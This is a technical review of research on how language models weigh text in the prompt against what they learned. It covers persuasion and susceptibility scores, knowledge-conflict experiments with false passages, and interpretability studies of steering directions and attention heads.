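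*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) defines its own persuasion score as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a model's answers before and after an argument, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. For the false capital, the score is 0.38 nats, calculated in the same way as the susceptibility of the two contexts. This score is convenient because it stays the same when the two distributions are swapped, never exceeds 0.69 nats, and remains finite when an answer has a probability of zero. But the other formula for a persuasion score gives 2.1 for the same change in the same model.

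### What made a context persuasive to the Pythia models?

Du and colleagues tested their scores on 122 relations, such as a country's capital or official language, from the fact database YAGO. For each relation they took 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 fake ones. They then wrote 600 one-sentence contexts per relation, six for each entity. A third were plain ("The capital of Slovenia is Gotham City"), a third added "definitely", and a third were negations ("is not"). They worded each question four ways, two open-ended and two yes-no.

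The models were six versions of Pythia, a family from 2023 with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They are far weaker than current models, and their developers trained them only to continue text, not to follow instructions. But their training data is public, so researchers can count how often an entity appears in it.

Pairing every question with every context requires about 29 million answer distributions per model. To reduce the computation, the researchers used only the probabilities of the next token rather than complete answers. As a result, the score can miss a changed answer. San José and San Salvador, the capitals of Costa Rica and El Salvador, both begin with "San", so if a false text made a model switch from one to the other, the probability of the first token would hardly change and the score would be close to zero. The score can also rise when the answer stays the same, for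 example if a text makes the model begin its reply with "the".

For open questions, contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were generally more persuasive than contexts about another entity at every model size, and this made a larger difference than either assertive wording or negation.

Adding "definitely" made contexts more persuasive for yes-no questions but generally not for open ones. The effect was largest in the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues suggest this is because smaller models are worse at using context and larger ones have stronger knowledge of their own. They also mention that "definitely" may simply make the word "Yes" more likely. The effect is mostly absent for open questions, where "Yes" isn't an answer, which favours this explanation.

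Negation changed the score significantly for 88% of the yes-no question types and 74% of the open ones in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Some negations were more persuasive than the plain statement and others less. It would be more useful to know which answers gained or lost probability. After "The capital of Slovenia is not Gotham City", a weak model might become more likely to answer Gotham City just because the name is in the prompt, and a KL divergence can't distinguish that from the intended effect.

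### Do familiar entities resist context?

The main hypothesis was that models depend less on context for entities they know. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility than fake ones in 73 of the 122 relations for open questions and 61 for yes-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and there was none in the smallest model. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. The pattern was clearer in the highest scores, which were lower for common pairs than for rare ones. Group size could explain some of that, since very common pairs are probably few, and the highest score in a small group tends to be lower than in a large one.

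The mix of contexts also affects what the difference means. Only six of the 600 contexts mention any given entity, and all 600 count equally. Suppose all six moved the model to a false capital, as in the example above, while the other 594 had no effect. The susceptibility score would be about 0.02 nats, even though the model changed its answer every time a text contradicted it. An entity's score therefore depends largely on how much statements about other entities affect the answer. A model that has never encountered Udo König, one of the invented people, may copy an answer from a sentence about someone else, and is probably less likely to do so when asked about the singer Adele. Ignoring statements about other people is a benefit of knowledge, but it isn't the same as resisting a direct contradiction. The judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* also changed their predictions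 less often on more frequent prompts. This extends the general pattern to newer models, though the measure there is how often predictions change.

### A weak check against actual answers

If the persuasion score measures persuasion, contexts that lead a model to give the answer they state should score higher than contexts that leave its original answer in place. Du and colleagues tested this for each relation in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. They compared the difference in average score with the differences from 10,000 random shuffles of the labels, and corrected for the number of tests. The expected difference was significant for 59% of the open question types and 34% of the yes-no ones.

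This pass rate is low for a check that should be easy, although some relations may have had too few changed answers to show a difference. The original answer to all the yes-no questions was "Yes", which helps explain the yes-no result. A context that raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.55 to 0.95 scores 0.41 nats without changing the answer, while one that lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45 changes the answer but scores only 0.02. Both scores follow from the formula's definition. It measures any change, including growing confidence in the same answer, so "persuasion" is a misleading name for it.

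The scores varied little when the researchers drew new sets of contexts or reworded the yes-no questions. They varied more between the two open-ended wordings. One was a question and the other was an unfinished sentence, which many more words can plausibly continue.

### Measuring movement towards a chosen answer

Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, added the missing direction. The user of their targeted persuasion score first chooses a target distribution $t$, such as one that gives the false capital a probability of 1. The score is how much closer the context brings the model to that target:

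$$\rho(c, q, t) = W\big(p(\cdot \mid q),\, t\big) - W\big(p(\cdot \mid c, q),\, t\big)$$

The baseline $p(\cdot \mid q)$ is now the model's answer distribution without the context. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another. One can picture each distribution as piles of sand, one pile per answer, with a price for carrying sand from each pile to each other pile. The distance is the price of the cheapest way to rearrange the first set of piles into the second. When the target is a single answer $a^*$, all the sand has to end up in one place, so there is only one way to do it:

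$$W = \sum_a p(a)\,\text{cost}(a, a^*)$$

In the basic version of the score, every other answer is at distance 1 from the target. The distance from the model's answer distribution to the target is then $1 - p(a^*)$, and the score is the change in the target's probability. In the example, the score is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 towards the false capital and 0.10 − 0.80 = −0.70 towards the right one. For the text that moved the model's answer to a third capital, the score towards the named capital is 0.

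A different cost function can account for how similar the answers are. For ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues set the cost to the difference between two ratings divided by nine. If a good review moves a model from a certain 2 to a certain 7 for a film, the score towards 9 is 5/9, or 0.56, whereas the basic version gives 0 because the probability of a 9 hasn't changed. For answers in words, they use the cosine distance between embeddings. Cosine distance is less suitable for facts. If the embeddings put the false capital close to the right one, a complete switch from the right capital to the false one would count as a small move, although the answer would be as wrong as any other false capital.

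### What the targeted score found

In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B answered 500 questions about official languages. Each prompt contained a false statement, and scores towards the false language were generally higher when the model gave that language as its answer. This is nearly guaranteed, because the model's answer is the most probable option and the score is the rise in the false language's probability. More usefully, some texts scored highly without changing the answer, as in the near tie described earlier.

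The second test asked the model to choose between four dictionary senses of a word, with and without a sentence that used the word in one of those senses. Across 400 senses of 100 words, the score towards the intended sense was significantly above zero in all but 7.75% of cases. For "backbone", sentences about courage, books and spines scored between 0.94 and 0.97, while sentences about a central source of support scored 0.008. That low score probably reflects the model's initial preference rather than a fault in the sentences. The probabilities of the four senses add up to 1, so the three high scores mean that the model must have strongly preferred the fourth sense from the start, which left little to gain. The basic score can never exceed 1 minus the target's unaided probability, so even the best possible evidence for a fact that a model already knows will score close to 0.

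The same limit complicates a finding about film reviews. Nguyen and colleagues used 1,000 films and reviews written by ChatGPT, and found that one or a few negative reviews moved the ratings more than the same number of positive ones. The gap closed as the number of reviews approached ten. But they tested negative reviews on films the model rated above average and positive reviews on films it rated below average. A film rated 8 can fall 8 points to a target of 0, while one rated 4 can rise only 5 points to a target of 9. Unless the two groups started equally far from their targets, part of the gap may come from the starting points. The same pattern appeared in a Llama and a Gemma model, but the starting points could have differed there too.

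Another experiment placed one negative review among nine positive ones, in each of the ten possible positions. On the version of the score that accounts for the distance between ratings, the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, in all four sizes of Qwen2.5 tested. The ratings the models gave didn't show this, so counting changed answers would have missed the effect. The effect was less clear in Gemma. Position may also explain why contradictory reviews had less influence in a combined text than on their own, since the researchers always placed those reviews in the middle.

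Researchers who use models to classify political texts often include long definitions of their terms, assuming these bring the model closer to expert judgement. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B place sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right, with the experts' average rating as the target. The definitions produced an average score of 0.011 for 785 sentences on social policy and 0.016 for 3,623 on economic policy. Giving five examples of expert ratings instead produced 0.062 on social policy and −0.072 on economic policy, where the examples moved the model away from the experts.

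The definitions moved many of the social sentences a long way, but some moved towards the experts and others away from them, so the average change was near zero. The variance was 0.095, a standard deviation of about 0.31, which is nearly thirty times the average.

In these experiments too, the researchers used next-token probabilities, though their definition also covers longer answers. Using only the next token matters less for a one-digit rating than for the name of a capital, which can span several tokens. The score also requires a finite list of answers, so for open questions one would first have to group the replies by meaning, as KScope does.

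### Movement is not correctness

The table applies the measures to four texts about a capital. The baseline for the persuasion score is the distribution without the text. Each distribution again lists the right capital, a false one and a third one.

| Effect of the text | Without text | With text | Answer flips? | Persuasion score (nats) | Towards the stated answer | Towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
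| False text, and the model follows it | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | Yes | 2.1 | 0.80 | −0.70 |
| False text, and the model switches to the third capital | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.85 | Yes | 1.3 | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| True text corrects the model | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | Yes | 2.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True text confirms what the model knew | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | No | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

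The persuasion score doesn't depend on which answer is right, so a text that misleads the model can score as high as one that corrects it. Susceptibility has the same limitation, so a high score for an entity could mean the model is easy to correct, easy to mislead or both. To find out whether a text helped, one has to use the right answer as the target, which requires an answer key.

False texts need to be scored against both the right answer and the answer the text states. In the first two rows, the right answer loses the same 70 points, so only the score towards the stated answer shows whether the model followed the text or was confused by it. The gain of 0.18 in the last row is close to the maximum possible gain of 0.20.

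## When does a model follow a text that contradicts what it learned?

Early studies of context-memory conflict seemed to disagree. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) found that models often kept a learned answer when the passage in the prompt stated a different one. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that models nearly always adopted the passage's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept about 47% of their answers in the earlier study and changed about 96% in the later one. The models in both studies are long out of date, but later experiments still use the studies' methods, so the reason their results differ still matters.

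### Swapping a name or writing a new passage

Longpre and colleagues created conflicts by swapping names in passages. In a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", then asked whom the US fought in the First World War. A model that follows the passage should answer Taiwan, and one that relies on its training should answer Germany. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, and reported the memorisation ratio, which is the share of answers giving the original name among those that gave either name.

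The 47% figure leaves out a lot of variation. For a T5 model (a Google model from 2019) that the researchers had trained on NQ, the ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and only 1.5% on new questions with new answers. On the first two sets of questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% in the smallest T5 model, with 60 million parameters, to at least 50% in the largest, with 11 billion.

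Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write new passages. They first asked each of eight models a question and had it explain its answer. They then chose a different answer and told ChatGPT to make up realistic evidence for it. One passage gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites the French government's website and mentions a royal palace there. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, since that suggested it wasn't sure. Finally, the models chose between their original answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

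With two such passages in the prompt, ChatGPT had a memorisation ratio of 3.7% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. This means that when it chose either the memorised answer or the passages' answer, it chose the passages' answer 96.3% of the time. This context-following rate ranged from 84% to 98% across the eight models.

### How much does coherence explain?

The best evidence that coherence matters comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested the same models on both swapped texts and newly written passages. The models tended to keep their original answers when they read swapped texts, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2, but followed the newly written passages. For example, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. after reading a swapped text in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. The monument is a leftover clue to the original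 answer, and a capable model may well treat "London" as a mistake. This would also explain why the larger Llama and Vicuna models were less likely than the smaller ones to follow the swapped texts.

Longpre and colleagues found something similar with absurd swaps. When they replaced a number or date with a name, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

The two kinds of passage also differed in more than coherence. The new passages contained reasons, invented sources and extra detail, and the check for support removed the weaker passages. For Vicuna-33B, that check reduced the number of PopQA questions from 7,624 to 3,787. A cleaner test would compare swapped texts with equally short new texts that contain no leftover clues or added evidence.

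Coherence also can't explain the whole gap between the two studies. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also used substitute answers, but found memorisation ratios below 3.6% on NQ and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained with several passages per question. Longpre and colleagues had trained T5 with one retrieved passage per question, which didn't always contain the answer. Models trained with worse passages ignored the passage more often when tested. Adding swapped passages to the training data reduced the memorisation ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. A model can evidently learn to follow even awkward texts if doing so was correct in training.

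Both studies also included cases where the model did not know the correct answer. Longpre and colleagues selected questions that T5 could answer when given the original passage, so it may have read some answers there without having learned them. That could account for much of the 1.5%. Du and colleagues, who proposed the susceptibility score, warn that the memorisation ratio is uninformative in such cases. Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly, and for these the contradicting passage gave the true answer. ChatGPT got 44% of the PopQA questions wrong before filtering, so many of the changed answers were probably corrections.

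### Passages on both sides

Models followed the contradicting passage much less often when the prompt also contained a passage supporting their own answer. With one passage for each answer, the memorisation ratio on PopQA ranged from 43% for ChatGPT to 65% for GPT-4. With two for each, it ranged from 54% to 76%, above the 50% expected from a model with no preference. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

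The order of the passages could matter more than this bias. Llama2-7B kept its answer 83% of the time when the contradicting passage came first and 33% when it came last. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage. An experiment with a fixed order could therefore find that a model usually keeps its answer or usually abandons it, depending on the order.

Xie and colleagues also replaced one passage at a time with a bare statement of its answer. Replacing the contradicting passage reduced how often ChatGPT chose that passage's answer from 57% to 19%, while replacing the supporting passage made almost no difference. So ChatGPT needed some evidence to abandon its own answer but hardly any to keep it, at least when the prompt included text on both sides.

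### One false sentence and five recent models

A single sentence can be enough to make a model contradict what it learned if nothing else in the prompt supports the model's own answer. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested this in May 2026 on 450 PopQA questions with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each question, he chose a random wrong answer of the right type and put it in a confident sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" (the film's director was Gus Trikonis).

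After recording each model's unaided answer, he used three prompts:

- In the lone-sentence prompt, the false sentence came directly before the question.
- The reminder prompt quoted the model's unaided answer, then gave the false sentence and the question.
- The conversation prompt began with the question and the model's own answer as an earlier exchange. The user's next message began "New source disagrees", followed by the false sentence and the question again.

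These tests took 8,970 calls to the models. Testing the effect of instructions on 100 questions took another 1,000. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | Lone sentence | Reminder | Conversation | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
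| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

Jeripity Venkata argues that conflicts between a text and what a model has learned fall into three "regimes". When the text stands alone, its quality should matter most. When it competes with an answer the model has already given, the model's certainty should matter most. When the task specifies which source to use, that instruction should outweigh both quality and certainty. He relates the competition to attention heads, which are components that move information between parts of the text. Some heads mainly carry learned facts, while others mainly carry information from the context.

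To test the role of certainty, he divided the questions into three equal groups by how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page each month. In the conversation prompt, Claude followed the false sentence for 95.3% of the obscure subjects, 88.0% of the middle group and 71.7% of the popular ones. Llama's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%. He also fitted a logistic regression for each model, where $p$ is the probability of following the sentence and $v$ the number of monthly views:

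$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta\,\ln(v+1)$$

For Claude, $\beta$ is about −0.39, so a tenfold increase in views multiplies the odds of following the sentence by about 0.41. If Claude follows the sentence 95% of the time for an obscure subject, the odds are 19 to 1. They fall to 7.7 to 1, or 89%, for a subject with ten times the views, and to 3.1 to 1, or 76%, for one with a hundred times the views. The other models' coefficients were between −0.38 and −0.50. Gemini's is the least reliable, because its rate of following the sentence differed by only 1.5 points between obscure and popular subjects and the effect wasn't significant in every analysis.

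In Jeripity Venkata's table, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 71.0% of the time for popular subjects and 94.6% of the time for obscure ones. In his discussion of safety, however, he gives 94.6% as the rate for popular subjects.

### Does the wording of the task decide the matter?

Changing the instructions produced the largest differences. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence in every scored answer. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rates of following the false sentence fell to between 6% and 71%. The idea that the task determines whether a model should rely on the document or its own knowledge comes from *Task Matters* (2025).

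Those percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither name. The results by popularity imply that Claude followed the sentence in 5 of its 100 answers. Five is 7.6% of 66, so the other 34 answers must have matched neither name. For Gemini, the same calculation gives 6 of 51, which leaves 49 unmatched. The instruction clearly stopped these models from repeating the false name in most answers, but it didn't always produce the learned answer. The paper's statement that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time is true only of the 66 answers that matched one of the two names.

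It is also unsurprising that a model disregards a document when instructed to. The result is more useful as a warning about other experiments, because two researchers can get very different rates of the same model following a document if only one writes "according to the document" in the prompt.

### How far to trust these results

Jeripity Venkata's paper is a preprint by a single researcher, and its main percentages include questions that the models couldn't answer. Without any context, the models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right. This hardly affects the result for the lone sentence. Claude answered 234 of the 450 questions correctly without context and failed to follow the sentence in only 4 of the 450 cases, so it followed the sentence on at least 98% of the questions it could answer. In the conversation prompt, Claude didn't follow the context about 66 times, so its following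 rate on those 234 questions could be as low as about 71%. We would need the results for those questions alone to know how firmly Claude keeps to a correct answer.

Besides including an earlier exchange, the conversation prompt is the only one that contains the words "New source disagrees", which point out the conflict and may encourage the model to question the new source. The paper attributes the lower rates to the model having already stated its answer, but those words could have caused some or all of the drop. Adding them to the lone-sentence prompt would separate the two effects.

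Automatic scoring adds some uncertainty. The program checked the replies for matching names but ignored words of fewer than six letters, so it could miss a short surname. It could also incorrectly score a reply such as "It was Gus Trikonis, not David Nutter", because the reply contains both names. Such replies are probably more common with the conversation prompt, where replies are more likely to discuss the disagreement.

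Popularity is only a rough guide to what a model knows, and it may also affect how absurd a false answer looks. One of the random wrong answers gave an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another gave a man who had died decades before the series *Breaking Bad* began in 2008 as one of its directors. A model can reject such answers without being sure of the right one. Jeripity Venkata removed 60 questions on which Llama had not followed the lone sentence, some of which had similarly implausible answers. The effect of popularity on Llama shrank by about half but remained significant. This is a harsh test, because Llama had answered most of the 60 correctly unaided. Measuring each model's answer distribution beforehand, as KScope does, would be better than using page views.

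The study never varied the coherence of a text, so its claim that quality matters most for a lone text rests on the earlier papers. Its own lone sentences were plain assertions without evidence, and most models followed them almost every time. This suggests that a text doesn't have to be eloquent for a model to follow it. It may be enough that the text contains no details, such as the Washington Monument, that point back to the original answer.

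### Confidence and plausible errors

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) studied certainty more directly, using the models' own probabilities on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. It gave six models of that time either a real excerpt containing the answer or the same excerpt with the answer changed by a small or large amount.

When their unaided answer was right and the excerpt was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 60.8% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31.3%. When the excerpt was right and their unaided answer was wrong, both models adopted the excerpt's answer about 90% of the time. Claude 3 Opus was therefore better at distinguishing right excerpts from wrong ones, not just less likely to use context.

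Wu and colleagues compared confidence with context following in the three models whose token probabilities were available. They calculated confidence from the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's reply without the excerpt. Chen and colleagues used the same measure, with the sign reversed, for uncertainty. The more confident the model was, the less often it followed the excerpt. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject. At −0.45, a rise in confidence from 0.50 to 0.60 goes with a 4.5-percentage-point fall in context following. Even at the steepest slope, a highly confident model can follow many wrong excerpts. The slopes describe averages over groups of questions, so they don't predict individual answers well.

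Models also generally followed wrong values less often the further those values were from the original. In one question, the true maximum dose was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without an excerpt. It accepted excerpts giving 30 mg or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the excerpt gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. This tendency protects against absurd errors, but models are more likely to accept a wrong dose that looks plausible, and such a dose could be more dangerous.

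An excerpt containing a false answer can lead a model to the right one. Without an excerpt, GPT-4o said that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv. When given an excerpt that used the joke name "Simpsonsopolis" for his birthplace, it correctly answered Simferopol. The rest of the excerpt may have helped the model recall the fact, or the model may have recognised the distorted name. Either way, the excerpt changed the answer even though the model didn't follow it.

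The wording of the prompt mattered here too, as expected. Wu and colleagues compared an instruction to follow the excerpt strictly with one that allowed reasonable judgement. The model followed the excerpt less often with the looser instruction, and its confidence made more difference to whether it did so.

The 60.8% for GPT-4o and the 98.4% for GPT-5.5 come from different tests, so they don't show that newer models are more easily misled. Wu and colleagues counted only cases where the model had been right, included wildly implausible values, and kept the surrounding text. Jeripity Venkata gave GPT-5.5 a single sentence and included questions that it couldn't answer.

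### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, varied how a user expressed the same false claim. They took 3,462 facts from PopQA and wrote a claim contradicting each one in 19 styles, or 65,778 statements in total. They tested 18 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analysed the 16 that had learned enough of the facts.

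Their July 2026 study avoids one weakness of Jeripity Venkata's by including only facts that the model knew. For the false claim that London is the capital of France, the model first had to answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is the capital and "no" when asked whether London is. It counted as following the context only if it reversed both answers after reading the claim. Asking both questions prevents a model that tends to answer "no" from looking more or less persuadable than it is. The context-following rate excludes cases in which the model reversed only one answer.

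Six styles ranked significantly higher than chance across the models: speech to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London"), commands such as "Remember that...", formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Questions, hedged claims, reports of someone else's belief and counterfactuals ranked significantly lower.

Some of these differences may reflect good comprehension more than persuasion. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so a model that still answers Paris has understood it correctly. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", a model is meant to answer as if that were true. The high ranks for formal language and speech to a child are more interesting, because those styles make the same claim as a plain statement. The rankings don't show how large the effects are, so a style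 could rank high in every model but change only a few more answers than the next one.

Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones. Most models trained to follow instructions also followed the claims less often than the versions without that training, but Qwen3-8B followed them 18 percentage points more often with it. Larger models usually know more obscure facts too, and these should be easier to override, so the effect of size is unlikely to come from larger models knowing only easier facts.

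This trend doesn't extend straightforwardly to commercial models, since Claude and GPT-5.5 followed nearly every single-sentence context in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. The type of question may matter. "Is Paris the capital of France?" includes the true answer and asks the model to judge it, while an open question after a single sentence looks more like a reading exercise. Asking the same models both kinds of question would show how much this matters. Persuasion scores could also reveal smaller shifts that neither study counts.

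### Are real documents different?

Most of these experiments used artificial texts that clearly state a false answer, but search engines return messier material. For *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites and up to five pieces of evidence for each, mostly web passages found with Google and Bing. Human annotators judged whether each of the 5,490 pieces supported or refuted its claim.

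About half of the texts did neither clearly, or didn't contain enough information. The usual conflict experiment doesn't include texts like these. Xie and colleagues did test passages about other subjects, and their results show that a text can change a model's answer without contradicting it. They used PopQA questions that each model had already answered. When given only one irrelevant passage, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72% of the time and its earlier answer only 10% of the time. Llama2-7B took an answer from the passage 92% of the time.

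Direct conflicts were also less common in the real material. In CounterFact, an artificial dataset of false statements, 97% of the texts supporting a claim contradicted the verdict Llama 3.1 8B gave on its own. The dataset was designed this way, but results from such datasets therefore describe a situation that users may seldom meet. Hagström and colleagues found that artificial texts exaggerated how strongly models respond to context. These texts also exaggerated models' tendency to move away from the answer a text supports, which was rare with real evidence.

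No single property of a text, such as its length or perplexity, predicted well how much the models used it. This is consistent with the feature rankings of Xiao and colleagues, in which length ranked high, because those rankings showed only which features contributed most to a combined prediction, not whether any of them predicted well alone. Length could also have a real effect and still show almost no correlation, because real texts differ in many ways at once. For example, a long article might be harder to use but contain better evidence.

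Whether the models used the evidence was more closely related to its source. Text from a fact-checking website may state that the claim is false, while an ordinary web page leaves the model to work out the verdict. The models may therefore have been responding to the stated verdict rather than the site's reputation. Checking claims is also a different task from answering questions, and some of the claims were probably unfamiliar to the models. These results therefore don't show how often a current model would give up a fact it knows well after an ordinary web search.

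## What happens inside the model when text and memory disagree?

A false sentence in the prompt can lead a model to answer that the capital of Poland is London. The sentence may have stopped the model from recalling Warsaw, or the model may have recalled both cities and ranked London higher. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, but researchers who have the model's weights can investigate by examining and altering its internal calculations.

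### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and keeps a list of 4,096 numbers for every token in the prompt. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token of the prompt into a score for every token it could produce next. Information about Warsaw or London has to reach that final list before it can affect the answer.

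Researchers can read these numbers with a probe, as Simhi and colleagues did to distinguish two kinds of error. A successful probe shows only that the information is there, and the information may track the model's behaviour without causing it. To test whether it is a cause, researchers can change the numbers and see whether the answer changes. This method, called activation steering, is different from steering by context, but it can help explain why a text in the prompt has the effect it does.

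### Training a model to follow or ignore a passage

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single internal signal that determines whether a model follows a passage. To find it, they needed a model that could follow or ignore a passage on request. They paired each question with a passage that gives a false answer, such as a paragraph claiming that Pasi Rautiainen, a Finn, had become a citizen of Tunisia. Each pair appeared twice, with different instructions. The correct answer was Tunisia when the model was told to consider only the context, and Finland when it was told to ignore the context.

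The models were scored by pair accuracy, the share of passages for which a model gives the right answer under both instructions. A model that always follows the passage gets half the answers right but has a pair accuracy of zero.

The researchers started with the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions. After further training on 2,048 examples, it reached about 90% accuracy on new passages from the same dataset, and 95% in the setup they then studied. Putting ten worked examples in the prompt, without further training, gave about 88%. Both methods did much worse on arithmetic problems in which the context changed the value of a number. For example, if the context includes 5 = 9, the model's answer to (5 + 1)/2 should be 5 when it follows the context and 3 when it ignores it.

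### One direction in one layer

To find where the instruction takes effect, Minder and colleagues ran the trained model on two prompts that differed only in the instruction. They copied the attention outputs at the final token from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, whichever instruction the model had received. The passage's answer had a low probability until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore probably carry information about which source to use, and later layers supply the answer.

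The researchers looked for this information in the residual stream after layer 16. Let $h$ be the list of numbers for the final token, and let $u$ be a direction, which is another list of the same size, scaled to have length 1. The dot product $u \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ extends along $u$. The intervention replaces this one value with a chosen constant $c$ and leaves everything at right angles to $u$ unchanged:

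$$\tilde{h} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

Changing the value from 4 to −6, for example, means subtracting $10u$ from $h$. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and optimised $u$ so that copying the value along it from a run with the opposite instruction would make the model give the opposite answer.

The next test used prompts without the instruction and set the value directly, to 6 for following the passage and −6 for ignoring it. The trained model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction also worked in the instruction-following model without the extra training, where pair accuracy reached 73%, well above that model's result with written instructions.

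The base model, which had learned only to continue text, had a pair accuracy of 0% without examples in the prompt. With ten examples, it did better than the trained model under the same intervention. The direction was relatively ineffective in a base model that had received the extra training, perhaps because that training had moved its weights furthest from those of the model in which the researchers found the direction.

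A pair accuracy of 83% means the model gave its learned answer in at least 83% of cases with the false passage still in the prompt, so the passage had not made the fact unavailable in those cases.

Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, but each model family needed its own direction and settings (150 and −100 for Gemma, −5 and 5 for Mistral). In all three families, the versions that were better at the task also had a larger difference between the two instructions in the value along the direction, with a correlation of 0.908 for Llama and above 0.87 for the others.

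The intervention shows that the direction can control the answer, which the correlation alone would not. It's less clear that the model normally uses this direction. The researchers chose $u$ because it flipped answers, and a direction optimised for that might work through a mechanism that plays little part in ordinary processing. It also works in the model without the extra training, which makes this less likely, although the two models share most of what they learned. The direction might also represent obedience to an instruction about context, since the prompts used to find it differed only in that instruction. Minder and colleagues suggest testing whether it affects instruction-following more generally. They also found that the method works best when the model can copy its answer from the passage.

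### Can one attention head hold the memory?

Earlier work tried to locate the competition between memory and prompt in individual attention heads. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied Pythia-1.4B, which has 384 heads (24 layers of 16). Their 62,992 prompts paired every country with every wrong capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London". For each head, they calculated how much its output raised the score of the memorised capital relative to the one in the prompt. They called heads that favoured the memorised capital "memory heads" and heads that favoured the prompt's capital "in-context heads".

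Multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of answers that gave the capital stated in the prompt from 26% to 86.2%, and cut the share that gave the memorised capital from 43% to 4%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's effect. If the head had been adding 1 point to Warsaw's lead over London, it would now subtract 0.7. The intervention pushes the model away from Warsaw, so the result doesn't show that this head alone had been keeping the other answers correct. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%.

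The words the head promoted most strongly were largely geographical, so it also wasn't a general store of facts. When Yu and colleagues used the same multiplier on CounterFact, which covers many subjects, the model gave fewer memorised and in-context answers and more invalid ones.

### Heads that change roles

An attention head can have opposite effects on the same kind of fact, depending on how the prompt presents the false answer. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma-2B one at a time by setting their outputs to zero. They used questions about capitals, with either a single false sentence or a coherent false passage in the prompt. The table shows how the probability of the false answer changed for the four heads whose removal raised it most in the single-sentence test.

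| Head removed | Single false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

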